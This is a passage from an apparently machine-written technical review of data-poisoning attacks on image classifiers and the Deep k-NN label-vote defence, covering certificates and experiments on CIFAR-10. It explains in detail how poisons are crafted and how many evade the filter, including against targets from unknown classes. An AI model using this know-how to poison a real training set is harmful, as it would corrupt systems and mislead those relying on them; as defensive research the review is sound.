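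The lower limit on k ensures enough votes to average out chance. The upper limit keeps the neighbourhood small. In D dimensions, the k nearest of n examples typically lie within a distance proportional to $(k/n)^{1/D}$. If this distance is small compared with S, few corrupted examples can fit inside the neighbourhood, and the clean ones outvote them. The term with Δ stops the neighbourhood from reaching places where the other label is more probable.

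Bahri and colleagues illustrated the role of spacing with a two-dimensional simulation. They mixed 100 clean examples with 100 mislabelled ones on a square grid and classified new points by their ten nearest neighbours. Accuracy fell as they shrank the grid, and they needed more clean examples to compensate.

The difficulty with poisons is that the attacker controls S. When S sets the upper limit on k, halving S divides that limit by $2^D$, which is 1,024 in the ten-dimensional space of CIFAR-10's class scores. If the poisons all collide with the same target, S is close to zero and no value of k is in range.

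The filter can still work when the range is empty. For example, 50 surrounding frogs still outvote five tightly grouped poisons at k = 10. The theorem's condition is sufficient but rather strict, because two corrupted examples that happen to lie close together can empty the range even if the vote would easily remove both. Bahri and colleagues leave open whether another measure would better describe how hard a set of corrupted examples is to filter. The constants are also unknown in practice, so a defender cannot use the formula to pick k for a real dataset.

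### Certificates for a nearest-neighbour classifier

A certificate against poisoning is a proof that a prediction stays the same whatever the attacker does with a limited number of examples. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that nearest-neighbour classifiers have such a certificate without modification, and their proof holds wherever the poisoned examples lie.

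Suppose that label a leads the vote on a test input with $s_a$ votes and label b is second with $s_b$. In the worst case, each example that the attacker adds, deletes or alters turns one vote for a into a vote for b, which narrows the gap by two. Leaving aside a small correction for ties, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of poisons e satisfies

$$e \le \left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b}{2} \right\rceil - 1 .$$

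With 40 votes for "frog" and one for "ship", the certificate covers up to 19 poisoned samples. Nineteen changed votes would leave the count at 21 to 20, and one more could reverse it. If k = 5,000 and the vote is 3,000 to 1,000, the certificate covers up to 999. A large k therefore helps, although Jia and colleagues found that it also lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

They compared this approach with two other certified methods, which train many classifiers on different parts of the data and let them vote. One poisoned example can corrupt several of those classifiers but only one nearest-neighbour vote. With 1,000 poisons allowed on MNIST, the accuracy that they could certify was 22.9% and 40.8% higher than with the two rivals. (This was for a version that counts all neighbours within a fixed radius. It allows a stronger proof, because an attacker may be able to change either of two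 predictions but lack the poisons to change both.)

The certificate depends on distances that the attacker cannot tamper with. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues used a fixed formula to describe each image by the directions of its edges, because someone might have poisoned a pretrained network. They also tried CLIP, a public network trained on 400 million captioned images, and assumed that it was clean. With 500 poisoned samples allowed on CIFAR-10, CLIP's features improved the certified accuracy by 43.0%.

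### A hard problem for the attacker?

Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, studied an attacker who inserts training examples to change the labels of as many chosen test inputs as possible. With k = 1, each test input has a ball around it that extends to its nearest training example. A new example anywhere inside the ball becomes the nearest one and decides the label. A single insertion therefore works best at a point that lies in as many balls as possible.

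Vartanian and colleagues proved that finding this point is NP-hard, even with one inserted example and k = 1. A method that always found it in polynomial time could also be used to solve a large family of difficult problems in polynomial time, and nobody has found such a method.

This does little to protect a defender, because an attacker doesn't need the best attack. Using an approximate search, Vartanian and colleagues changed the labels of more than half of 50 chosen inputs by inserting ten examples into training sets of several thousand. They tested it on MNIST and on a dataset of sensor readings from people's movements. Compressing the MNIST images from 784 numbers to 32 reduced the attacker's success by 12% to 26% and raised the classifier's error by less than 1%. On the movement data, compression was less effective against the attack and reduced accuracy more.

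The hardness also comes from having many test inputs to change at once. A triggerless attack has one target and so one ball, centred on that target. This case is trivial for an attacker who can place an example anywhere in feature space. In practice, the difficulty is making a natural-looking picture land at the centre, which the NP-hardness proof does not address.

### Why none of this certifies Deep k-NN

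The certificate of Jia and colleagues protects the label that a nearest-neighbour vote assigns to a test input. Deep k-NN uses the vote only to decide which training examples to keep. A neural network then learns from those examples and makes the final prediction, and no theorem here limits how much one surviving poison can affect that network. In the frozen-network experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, a single poison was enough for the attack to succeed every time.

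Learned features are the other obstacle. If the feature extractor trained on the suspect data, one poison can shift the feature vectors of many examples and so change many votes, which breaks the assumption that each poison accounts for only one vote. The theorem of Bahri and colleagues has the same gap, because it treats feature vectors as given, while their method gets them from a network that may have trained on the corrupted labels. The hardness result does not help either, because it concerns attacks on a nearest-neighbour classifier and gives no lower limit on what an approximate attack can achieve.

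Part of the certificate does carry over if the feature extractor is frozen and trustworthy. A clean frog image whose label leads by 39 votes will pass the filter unless the attacker uses at least 20 poisons. This protects clean examples from wrongful removal but does not ensure that the filter removes the poisons. Their removal still depends on the condition on k, which an adaptive attacker (one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it) can try to violate.

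A defender who needs a proof could drop the final network and classify inputs directly by the neighbour vote, using features from a trusted outside source. This classifier would be slower, because every prediction needs a search through the training set, and it would lose some accuracy if k is large enough to give a useful certificate.

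## How well did it work in its first experiments?

No theorem shows that Deep k-NN protects a neural network, so the evidence for it is experimental. One research group ran the first experiments. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Strong Baseline Defenses Against Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks*, tested the defence against the feature collision and convex polytope attacks on CIFAR-10. Peri and colleagues (2020) published an expanded version, adding a study of how to choose k and what to do when one class is rare. In both versions, the label test removed more than 99% of the poisons, and none of the attacks worked afterwards.

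Two members of the group, Huang and Goldstein, had co-written both of the original attack papers, so the group probably reproduced the attacks faithfully.

### Feature collision

The first experiment used the harder of the two settings from Shafahi and colleagues, in which all layers of the network keep learning. The network was a scaled-down AlexNet, an early design for image classifiers. It first learned from clean CIFAR-10 images, then went through the training set ten more times with 50 poisons included.

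This attack often fails even without a defence. It succeeded in 53% of trials when Shafahi and colleagues chose target airplanes at random, and in 70% when they chose airplanes that the network already classified with low confidence. Gupta and colleagues kept only poison sets that had worked against the undefended network, so the attack success rate without a defence was 100% by construction. They tested 16 sets, with 800 poisons in all.

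With k set to 5,000, the number of training images in each class, the label test removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. The attack failed in all 16 runs. The network trained on the remaining images classified 74.6% of the test images correctly. Shafahi and colleagues had reported 74.5% for the same design without poisons, so the filtering did not visibly reduce accuracy.

With only 16 runs, an attack that still worked 17% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never succeeding.

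The test's precision was also low. In each run, it removed about 300 clean images (0.6% of the clean data), compared with 50 poisons, so only about one removed image in seven was a poison. Losing 300 clean images hardly affects accuracy, because they are a tiny part of CIFAR-10. But a defender trying to find out whether somebody had attacked the data would learn little from the removed images, because most would be clean.

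### Convex polytope

The second experiment used transfer learning with a frozen feature extractor. Zhu and colleagues had trained networks on 4,800 images from each CIFAR-10 class and held back the other 200. They drew the small training set in the worked example above from those 200. It had 50 images per class and five ship poisons, and the target was a frog.

The victim network could have any of eight designs. The attacker had used six of these designs, with different starting weights, as substitutes when making the poisons, and had not used the other two. Gupta and colleagues again counted only successful attacks, which left 102 sets of five poisons.

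With k = 50, again the class size, the label test removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images, or about 21 clean images per set. About one in five of the removed images was a poison. The attack never succeeded afterwards, and average accuracy was 93.9%.

Gupta and colleagues plotted the frogs and ships in the feature space of one of the eight networks. The test removed all the poisons around the target, along with some frogs at the edge of their class, but no clean ships. When they looked at the images, they saw no clear difference between the clean ones the test removed and those it kept.

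### Comparison with simpler filters

Gupta and colleagues ran three other filters on the same poisons. A distance-to-centroid filter computes the average feature vector of each class (its centroid) and removes a fixed share of the images, starting with those furthest from it. They adapted this filter from earlier work on poisoning, including *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of a class in feature space and removes the images outside it. The third filter removes images at random and serves as a control.

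| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 0% | 74.6% |
| Feature collision | Distance to centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 74.6% |
| Feature collision | One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| Feature collision | Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 87.5% | 74.5% |
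| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 0% | 93.9% |
| Convex polytope | Distance to centroid | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 93.4% |
| Convex polytope | One-class SVM | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 70.1% | 91.7% |
| Convex polytope | Random removal | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 66.8% | 91.3% |

(The paper's text gives 1% as the share of images removed at random in the feature collision experiment, but its table gives 10%. The table is almost certainly right, since removing 1% would have caught about eight poisons, not 84.)

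The distance filter nearly matched Deep k-NN on the convex polytope attack, but it was helped by removing as many images from the poisoned class as there were poisons. The results fit a setting that removes the furthest 10% of each class, or five images out of 50. Five of the ship images were poisons, so the filter must have removed all five and no clean ships in almost every set. The clean images it removed came from the other nine classes, which it also had to trim because the defender doesn't know which class contains the poisons. In the feature collision experiment, the filter removed 1% of each class, or 50 images out of 5,000, which again matched the number of poisons. A real defender would not know that number and could easily set the share too low.

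Even with this help, the distance filter missed half of the feature collision poisons. One likely reason is that it measures only how far an image is from the centroid of its class, not which images are nearest to it. A frog photographed from a strange angle may lie as far from the average frog as a poison does, but its nearest neighbours may still be frogs. The label test would then keep it, while the distance filter may remove it and leave a poison behind. Gupta and colleagues mention another weakness, that poisons can shift the centroid of a small class.

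The one-class SVM did badly on both attacks. On the convex polytope attack, it removed more than twice as many poisons as random removal did, but the attack succeeded slightly more often than with random removal (70.1% against 66.8%). It did no better on the two designs that the attacker had not used, although it removed a larger share of the poisons there (31% and 24%, against 22% overall). Perhaps it removed several poisons from some sets and none from others, or mostly removed poisons that contributed little to surrounding the target.

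Keeping only successful attacks creates a bias, because some of them succeeded partly by luck and would fail if the same network were trained again on the same data. Removing random samples shows roughly how large this effect can be, since it also involves retraining but does little to find the poisons. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to 87.5% in one experiment and to 66.8% in the other. Deep k-NN's 0% in both experiments should therefore be compared with these rates rather than with 100%, and the difference is still very large.

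The convex polytope attack also seems less able to survive the loss of a few poisons than the feature collision attack. Random removal took out about five of the 50 feature collision poisons each time, and the attack still worked in 14 of 16 runs. In the convex polytope experiment, random removal took out 9% of the poisons. At that rate, about 38% of the sets should lose at least one of their five poisons, which is close to the 33% of attacks that failed. Losing a single poison may often be enough to stop this attack, although retraining alone could explain some of the failures.

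Against the convex polytope attack, the distance filter removed more clean images than the one-class SVM but left a more accurate model. Deep k-NN removed the fewest and had the highest accuracy. Differences in which images were removed may explain part of the gap in accuracy. The output layer learned from only 500 images and fitted them very closely, so a few untypical images could distort it, and removing them may help. Wilson's editing rule improved nearest-neighbour classifiers in much the same way.

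### Adversarial training

The fourth alternative, adversarial training, removes no training samples. The network learns from images that a program keeps altering to fool it, which makes its features less sensitive to small pixel changes. Gupta and colleagues trained a network this way, with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, and used it as the feature extractor.

The convex polytope attack then failed because the poisons could not get near the target. In an ordinary network, the poisons are far from the target in the early layers and close to it in the last two. In the adversarially trained network, they stayed far from it in the last layers too, among the other ships.

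Adversarial training lowered accuracy to 79.8%, while the same design stayed above 92% with the other defences. Adding the label test would probably help little against these attacks, since a poisoned sample that stays among ships has neighbours with its own label and passes the test.

### Choosing k

The best k depends on the size of the dataset, so Peri and colleagues divide k by the number of training images in a class. Both experiments above used a ratio of 1, the lower end of their recommended range of 1 to 2.

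A ratio of 1 makes k more than twice the number of poisons if there are fewer than half as many poisons as images in a class, and a ratio of 2 does so if there are fewer poisons than images in a class. Aghakhani and colleagues later saw the same condition on k in their own measurements.

For the five poisons in the worked example, k = 9 is a ratio of only 0.18, so the recommended range leaves a wide margin. However, a larger k removes more clean images. In the feature collision experiment, Gupta and colleagues found that k = 3 removed 0.004% of the clean images (about two images), k = 5,000 removed 0.6% and k = 10,000 removed 1.3%. Accuracy barely changed, so they considered the class size a reasonable choice for k.

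At even larger values of k, more clean images fail the label test, and Peri and colleagues found that accuracy fell once the ratio of k to the number of images per class exceeded 4. With 50 images per class, a ratio of 4 means k = 200, so each neighbourhood covers two fifths of the dataset.

The effect is probably stronger in a small dataset, such as 500 images used to train an output layer, than in CIFAR-10, which still has more than 49,000 images after losing 1.3%. Readers can check these results with the group's code, *Deep KNN Defense Against Clean Label Poisoning Attacks*, which includes ready-made convex polytope poisons and scripts for testing different values of k and class sizes.

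### Scoring a filter with one number

To compare values of k, Peri and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines both kinds of mistake in one score. Let TP be the number of poisons removed, FN the number of poisons kept, FP the number of clean images removed and TN the number of clean images kept. Then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} .$$

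The score is 1 if a filter removes every poisoned image and no clean ones, about 0 if it removes images at random, and −1 if it removes every clean image and no poisoned ones.

Plain accuracy, the share of images that the filter treats correctly, would be misleading here because poisons are so rare. In the convex polytope experiment, there were five poisons and 495 clean images. A filter that did nothing would treat 99% of the images correctly. Deep k-NN removed all five poisons and about 21 clean images, so it treated only about 96% correctly, although it stopped every attack. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC for such lopsided data because it is high only if the method does well on both groups. By their convention, the filter that does nothing scores 0. The figures for Deep k-NN give

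$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{5 \cdot 474 - 21 \cdot 0}{\sqrt{26 \cdot 5 \cdot 495 \cdot 474}} \approx 0.43 .$$

For the distance filter, which also removed nearly all the poisons but lost 45 clean images per set, the same calculation gives about 0.30.

Deep k-NN stopped every attack but had an MCC of only 0.43, because the MCC penalises low precision heavily. A defender facing a triggerless attack cares much more about missed poisons. A filter that removed three of the five poisons and no clean images would have a much higher MCC, 0.77, but the two remaining poisons might still be enough to get the target misclassified. The MCC is therefore useful for choosing between values of k that all stop the attack, but it should not be used to choose between a filter that stops the attack and one that may not.

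### When one class is rare

Both experiments used classes of equal size, which real datasets seldom have. Peri and colleagues therefore repeated the convex polytope test with fewer images of frogs, the target's true class, and left the other classes at 50 images each. They kept k at 100, twice the size of each of the other classes.

The defence became less reliable when there were fewer than 35 frogs, or 0.7 times the number of images in each other class. At k = 100, a poison's neighbourhood then contains at most 34 frogs. The training set has 49 other ships, including the other four poisons. If 34 or more of them are in the neighbourhood, "ship" wins or ties the vote and the poison stays in the training set.

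The failure seems to come from the large k, not from a shortage of frog images. At k = 20, thirty frog images around the poisons would easily outvote five poisons. But a defender who has to guess the number of poisons cannot safely choose a k that small.

Peri and colleagues then tested their remedy, which was to copy images from the smaller class. When they used copies to bring the number of frog images up to 50, the defence worked almost every time, however few there had been at first.

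Copying improved the MCC only slightly but made it nearly constant across class sizes. Without copying, the MCC was lowest when the frogs were only modestly outnumbered. Peri and colleagues attribute this to the test both removing clean frogs and keeping poisons at those class sizes.

Copying also raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, by 8% when frogs were very rare. Some of this gain is probably unrelated to poisons, since a classifier trained on few frog images tends to misclassify frogs, and repeating those images is a common way to correct that.

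### How the design helped the defence

The 99% recall counts only poisons from successful attacks, and recall over all poisons might be lower. The successful sets are probably those whose poisons came closest to the target, and these are also the easiest for the label test to find. Counting only successful attacks is still a reasonable way to measure how many working attacks the filter stops, since a poison set that fails does no harm. This choice affects the attack success rate less than it affects recall.

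A bigger advantage was that the feature extractor had trained on clean data. In the feature collision experiment, this data even included the clean images that the label test then checked. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, point out that this is a strange situation, in which the attacker can change the training set only for the last few passes. The victim already has a clean copy of nearly all the data and a network trained on it, so they have little obvious reason to train again on a poisoned version.

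It also makes the figure of 0.6% too optimistic. Shafahi and colleagues report that this network classified 100% of its training images correctly but only 74.5% of new ones. It had already learned to group the clean training images by their labels, so very few of them failed the vote. If the defender had used the same network to check clean images it had never seen, the test might well have removed closer to a quarter of them.

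The convex polytope experiment is better in this respect. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe its 500 images as a sample of the pre-training data, but Zhu and colleagues say they held these images back. If Zhu and colleagues are right, the network had not seen the images before, although they came from the same collection as its training data. The test removed 4.3% of the clean images, close to the roughly 6% of test images that the finished models got wrong. For a defender with new data and a good feature extractor, 4.3% is the more realistic of the two experiments' figures.

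Gupta and colleagues' 510 poisons are also much weaker evidence than 510 independent ones would be. The team says it used the same setups as Zhu and colleagues, who made all their poisons from the same five ships and aimed them at 50 frogs. If so, all 510 are altered versions of five pictures, and some of the 102 sets must share a target. Ships and frogs are also easy to tell apart, so the test could do worse on classes that overlap, such as the cats and dogs that Dey and Islam studied. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the success of the attacks themselves varies dramatically with the pair of classes.

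The victim models were unusually easy to attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated both attacks with randomly chosen classes and images, running 100 trials of each. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and convex polytope in 88%. When the victim trained on randomly flipped and cropped images, as is standard, the rates fell to 51% and 19%.

Both attacks also made large changes to the images. The convex polytope attack could change each pixel value by up to 25.5, and the feature collision attack had no fixed limit. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that the feature collision attack made unrecognisable. A limit of 8 made both attacks less successful. It might also make the poisons harder to detect, because a poison that cannot move as far in feature space may not reach the frogs. The first experiments did not test this.

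Finally, both attacks predate the label test, so neither was designed to evade it. Koh and colleagues had already tested five filters on linear classifiers, including the distance-to-centroid filter and one that removes examples far from their nearest neighbours, whatever their labels. The filters stopped every existing attack they tried, but none of the three new attacks they designed to evade them. With 3% poisoned data, these new attacks could raise a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. Koh and colleagues warn that testing a defence only against basic attacks may give "a false sense of security".

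## What if there are many poisons, or the target belongs to no known class?

Aghakhani and colleagues evaluated the label test under harder conditions than the first experiments did. They used a stronger attack of their own, Bullseye Polytope, with up to 25 poisons instead of five, and they tried targets that belong to none of the training classes.

### An attack centred on the target

The convex polytope attack of Zhu and colleagues surrounds the target with poisons but does not draw it towards the middle. Once the target is just inside the hull, moving it further in brings no gain, so it tends to end up near the edge. It can then fall outside the hull in the victim's network, which arranges the images a little differently from the attacker's substitute networks.

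Bullseye Polytope gives all n poisons the same weight from the start. In each substitute network, it tries to minimise the distance between the target and the plain average of the poisons,

$$\Bigl\lVert \varphi(t) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \varphi(p_j) \Bigr\rVert ,$$

while keeping every pixel within the perturbation budget.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether the centring itself helped by running nine versions of the attack with fixed but unequal weights. The attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were more equal. It is also faster than the convex polytope attack, because the program no longer has to search for weights. Making ten poisons took 7 minutes instead of 603, so an attacker can make more of them in the same time.

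The centre can also be the average of several photographs of one object. In tests with pictures of cars, this version made the victim misclassify 49.56% of photographs taken from angles the attacker had not used. Experiments on the label test used a single target image each time.

Bullseye poisons survive the label test more often when k is small. At k = 1, the test removed 3.18 of five Bullseye poisons on average but 4.28 of five convex polytope poisons. The attacks then succeeded in 20.5% and 6.75% of trials. (The paper's text calls this a 4.75-fold difference, but the figures in its table give about three.)

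At k = 1, a poison passes the test only if its nearest neighbour has the label "ship". At k = 22, nearly all poisons from both attacks failed, so their 22 nearest neighbours must be mostly frogs. When a poison passes at k = 1, its nearest neighbour is therefore probably another poison, which suggests that Bullseye poisons lie closer to one another than convex polytope poisons do.

Equal weights may be the reason. In both attacks, each step pulls every poison's feature vector in the same direction, with a force proportional to that poison's weight. Equal weights pull the poisons equally, so they may move together, while unequal weights move some poisons much further than others and spread the group out.

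Most of Bullseye's advantage against the filter comes from more of its poisons surviving. When the test removed about 3.8 of five poisons from each attack, the success rates were 11.75% for Bullseye (at k = 3) and 8% for convex polytope (at k = 2). That gap of 3.75 percentage points is close to the 5.25-point gap without any defence, where the rates were 42.5% and 37.25%.

### Five, ten and twenty-five poisons

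Aghakhani and colleagues used the same setting as the worked example (500 images, ship poisons and a frog as the target), with a frozen feature extractor, which favours the label test. They made a set of poisons for each of 50 frogs and tried every set on eight victim networks, so each success rate below comes from 400 trials. They assumed that the attacker did not know about the label test, so these are not adaptive attacks. They counted all attacks, whereas Peri and colleagues had kept only those that worked without a defence.

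| k | 5 poisons: average removed | 5 poisons: attack success rate | 10 poisons: average removed | 10 poisons: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 42.5% | – | 57.75% |
| 1 | 3.18 | 20.5% | 4.30 | 49.25% |
| 4 | 3.48 | 14.75% | 3.94 | 46.75% |
| 8 | 4.77 | 1.25% | 5.68 | 31.25% |
| 10 | 4.97 | 0% | 6.53 | 26.5% |
| 18 | 4.98 | 0% | 9.50 | 3% |
| 22 | 4.98 | 0% | 9.91 | 0.25% |

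The condition derived earlier, k > 2(n − 1), requires a k of at least 9 for five poisons and at least 19 for ten. The results fit this well. With five poisons, the attack still succeeded occasionally at k = 8 and never at k = 10. With ten, it succeeded in 3% of trials at k = 18 and in one of 400 trials at k = 22. If a defender had planned for five poisons and chosen k = 10, more than a quarter of attacks with ten poisons would have succeeded.

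The condition describes the worst case, in which all ten poisons are one another's nearest neighbours. Each would then have tied 9 to 9 at k = 18 and stayed in the training set. The poisons were not quite that tightly packed, and the test removed 9.5 of them on average.

Removing only some of the poisons helps little. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 28% of trials with three poisons, 42.5% with five and 49.5% with seven. At k = 4, the label test left about six poisons out of ten, and the attack succeeded in 46.75% of trials, about what would be expected from six poisons without a defence. At k = 8, the test left just over four, and the attack succeeded in 31.25% of trials.

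With 25 poisons and no defence, the attack succeeded in about 75% of trials. The label test found all of the poisons once k was about twice their number, and at k = 50 the attack never succeeded. Half of the ship images were poisons, but the 50 frog images could still outvote them.

A k of 50 is the lower end of the range that Peri and colleagues recommend for classes of 50 images, and it is just enough to detect 25 poisons. Detecting 30 tightly grouped poisons would require a k of at least 59.

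De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, argue that filters which look for unusual feature vectors, including the label test, are effective only against attackers with few poisons. That seems too strong for the label test, because its limit depends on how many images of the target's true class surround the poisons, and here it worked against poisons that made up 5% of the training data. But the poisons do have to lie among those images, and on the full CIFAR-10 training set Han and colleagues detected an average of only 64.5 to 219.2 of 500 Bullseye poisons at k = 5,000.

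Ships and frogs may also be an unusual pair. In a smaller experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of poison class and true class, with five targets each. Ship poisons with a frog target had the highest success rate, 87.5% (35 out of 40 trials), against an average of 41%. For CIFAR-10 targets, they ran the label test only on this pair, so it is unclear how well the vote would do on pairs whose classes overlap.

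### How many clean images the test removes

At k = 22, the label test removed about 31 images to catch 9.9 of ten poisons, a precision of just under one third. With five poisons, it removed about 27 images to catch them, so the precision was only 19%.

The number of clean images lost was almost the same in both cases, about 21, or a little over 4% of the clean data. Peri and colleagues lost the same share in their convex polytope experiment. These are probably images whose features lie closer to another class whether or not anyone has attacked the data. A defender who sees the test remove 20 images out of 500 therefore has no reason to suspect an attack. Precision rose with ten poisons only because there were more poisons to find.

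The test removes clean images even when k is small. At k = 1, it removed about 33 of them, since a single unusual neighbour was enough to make it reject an image.

In the worked example, a group of poisons could also get nearby clean frogs removed if k was too small. That effect was minor in these experiments, where the test removed at most about 1.4 more clean images with ten poisons than with five, whatever the value of k.

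### Why the centroid filter breaks down

Aghakhani and colleagues ran the same attacks against the distance-to-centroid filter. With five poisons, removing the 10% of each class furthest from its centroid, 50 images in total, cut the success rate to 0.25%. The label test stopped the attack by removing about 26 images.

(At its mildest setting, the filter removed one poison out of five, and the convex polytope attack's success rate fell only from 37.25% to 30.25%. This makes it less likely that the loss of a single poison explains most of the failures after random removal in the first experiments. Retraining probably accounts for more of them.)

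With ten poisons, the filter had to remove 20% of the data to reduce the attack's success rate to 0.25%. Because the filter trims all ten classes equally and the poisons come from only one, at most one in ten of the removed images can be a poison.

The filter failed against 25 poisons. Removing 40% of the training set lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. At this setting the filter removed 20 of the 50 ship images, so at least five poisons remained, and Aghakhani and colleagues point out that each remaining poison has more influence when there are fewer clean images.

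The shift of the centroid probably did even more damage. If a share s of a class consists of poisons, and $a$ and $b$ are the average feature vectors of its clean images and its poisons, the centroid is

$$(1-s)\,a + s\,b .$$

With five poisons out of 50, the centroid lies a tenth of the way from the clean ships to the poisons, so the poisons are easy to recognise by their greater distance from it. With 25 poisons, the centroid lies exactly halfway. The poisons are then no further from it, on average, than the clean ships, so distance to the centroid is nearly useless for telling them apart.

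### More poisons than images of the true class

The label test also fails past a certain point, but that point depends on the number of frogs rather than ships. Aghakhani and colleagues found that when the training set contained fewer images of the target's true class than poisons, most poisons passed the test and the attack stayed active.

This is the limit described earlier. Once a poison has more poisons than frogs around it, raising k cannot give the frogs a majority over the poisons. The exception is a poison that lies close to several frogs and away from the other poisons.

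In a balanced training set, an attacker who can only alter existing images would find it hard to make the poisons outnumber the target's true class. With 50 images in each class, even poisoning every ship would not produce more poisons than there are frogs. The attack becomes much easier if the attacker can add images, or if the target's true class is rare. A face recognition system, for example, may have hundreds of photographs of one person and only a handful of another, and the attacker can choose a target with few photographs.

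Peri and colleagues recommend copying the images of the rare class, which should help here too. But the copies lie where the originals do, so they add no votes near the target if the few original frogs look quite unlike it. They tested copying with only five poisons, so its value against a large group is uncertain.

### Targets outside the known classes

Sometimes the target's true class is not in the training set. For example, an intruder who wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for an employee is unlikely to have photographs in its training data. Aghakhani and colleagues describe such a target as an unclassified object that the attacker wants to "smuggle in".

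One experiment used ten pictures of flowers, a class CIFAR-10 doesn't have, as targets, each surrounded with 25 ship poisons. At k = 50, which had completely stopped the attack on frogs, the attack on flowers still succeeded in 66% of trials. Only a k above 150 stopped it completely. The label test then removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean, which is about twice as many clean images as in the frog experiments.

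The failure at k = 50 comes from the plurality rule. Nearly all the clean images around a frog target have the label "frog", so their votes add up against the poisons. A flower has no such group around it, so its clean neighbours may come from several classes and split their votes. "Ship" can then remain the most common label with less than half of the votes.

If the opposing votes may be split among c classes, the formula derived earlier requires k > (c + 1)(n − 1). For 25 poisons, k must be at least 49 with one opposing class, 73 with two and 145 with five. The measured value of more than 150 would fit a vote split among five or six classes. The real number of classes could be smaller, because the formula leaves out clean ships, which also vote for the poisons' label.

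At k = 150, each neighbourhood covers 30% of the training set. The test can still remove the poisons if one class is common enough among those neighbours, for instance because the network's features for flowers are slightly closer to those for birds than to those for trucks. But the test can also remove clean images. Each has only 49 other images of its own class, so at least 101 of its 150 neighbours have a different label. If the image is near the edge of its class, a nearby class can easily outnumber its own among those neighbours.

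A defender who follows the usual advice and keeps k between 50 and 100 would not search this widely. Copying images does not help either, because there is no flower class to copy. The evidence comes from only ten flowers and one poison class, so the exact figures could change a lot with other targets. Still, the split vote should be a problem whenever the target looks a little like several classes but not much like any.

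An attacker could benefit from either weakness without knowing about the label test. Adding poisons makes the attack more effective even when there is no defence, and the intruder the attacker wants to let in may simply be someone whose face is not in the training set.

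## Do later experiments confirm the first results?

Later experiments only partly confirm the first results. Between 2022 and 2026, four research groups proposing their own defences ran Deep k-NN for comparison. Where they measured how many poisoned samples it caught, it usually missed most of them, but the attacks often stopped working anyway. These groups had little reason to find the best settings for a rival method, so the details of each experiment matter.

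### An attack on the training updates

The attacks in the first experiments place poisons near the target in the feature space of a network that the attacker can study. This works badly if the victim trains from scratch, because the victim's feature space doesn't exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues designed gradient matching for this case in *Witches' Brew* (2020).

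A network learns in small steps. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of images and computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight. The gradient tells the algorithm how to change the weights so that the loss (a measure of the network's error on those images) goes down. If the attacker could add the target frog to the training set with the label "ship", its gradient would teach the network to call it a ship. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, but can alter pictures of ships until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. The attack tries to minimise

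$$1 - \cos\Bigl(\nabla_\theta L(t, \text{ship}),\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L(p_i, \text{ship})\Bigr),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, t is the target, $p_i$ are the poisons and L(x, ship) is the loss on image x with the label "ship". The expression is 0 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the two directions stay roughly aligned and the training steps are small enough, each step that fits the poisoned data also moves the target towards "ship". The attacker can align the directions for only one set of weights, taken from a network the attacker has trained. But in a training run that Geiping and colleagues plotted, the alignment stayed positive throughout.

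The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and ε = 16. Most later studies also use ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. With everything else unchanged, the success rate was 3.75% using the goal of Bullseye Polytope and 1.25% using that of feature collision.

The formula doesn't require a poison to lie near the target in feature space. The gradient covers the weights of every layer, so two images can push most of the weights in similar directions even if their last-layer features differ. Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to align with the target's gradient, so a single poison can contribute a little while its features still resemble those of an ordinary ship.

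The output layer is an exception. For an image x labelled "ship", the gradient of its weights is

$$\bigl(q(x) - e_{\text{ship}}\bigr)\,\varphi(x)^{\top},$$

where q(x) lists the predicted probabilities of the classes, and $e_{\text{ship}}$ has a 1 for "ship" and 0 for everything else. Two such gradients can only point in the same direction if the feature vectors do. When φ is frozen and only the output layer learns, gradient matching therefore becomes similar to Bullseye Polytope, and the label test should have a better chance of catching it than in from-scratch training.

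### Early tests against gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues argued that filters would fail against their attack. They measured how far poisons and clean images lay from the centre of the poison class in the victim's feature space, and the distances were similarly distributed for both groups. They then tried a filter that removes outliers. Of 500 images removed, 248 were poisons, compared with 200 expected from random removal. Of 1,000 removed, 467 were poisons, compared with an expected 400.

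This was a hard test for an outlier filter because Geiping and colleagues had poisoned 2,000 images, or 40% of a class of 5,000, and a group that large shifts the centre of the class towards itself. They did not run the label vote, although they cite Peri and colleagues' method among the defences that their attack defeats. The similar distances suggest that the vote would struggle too.

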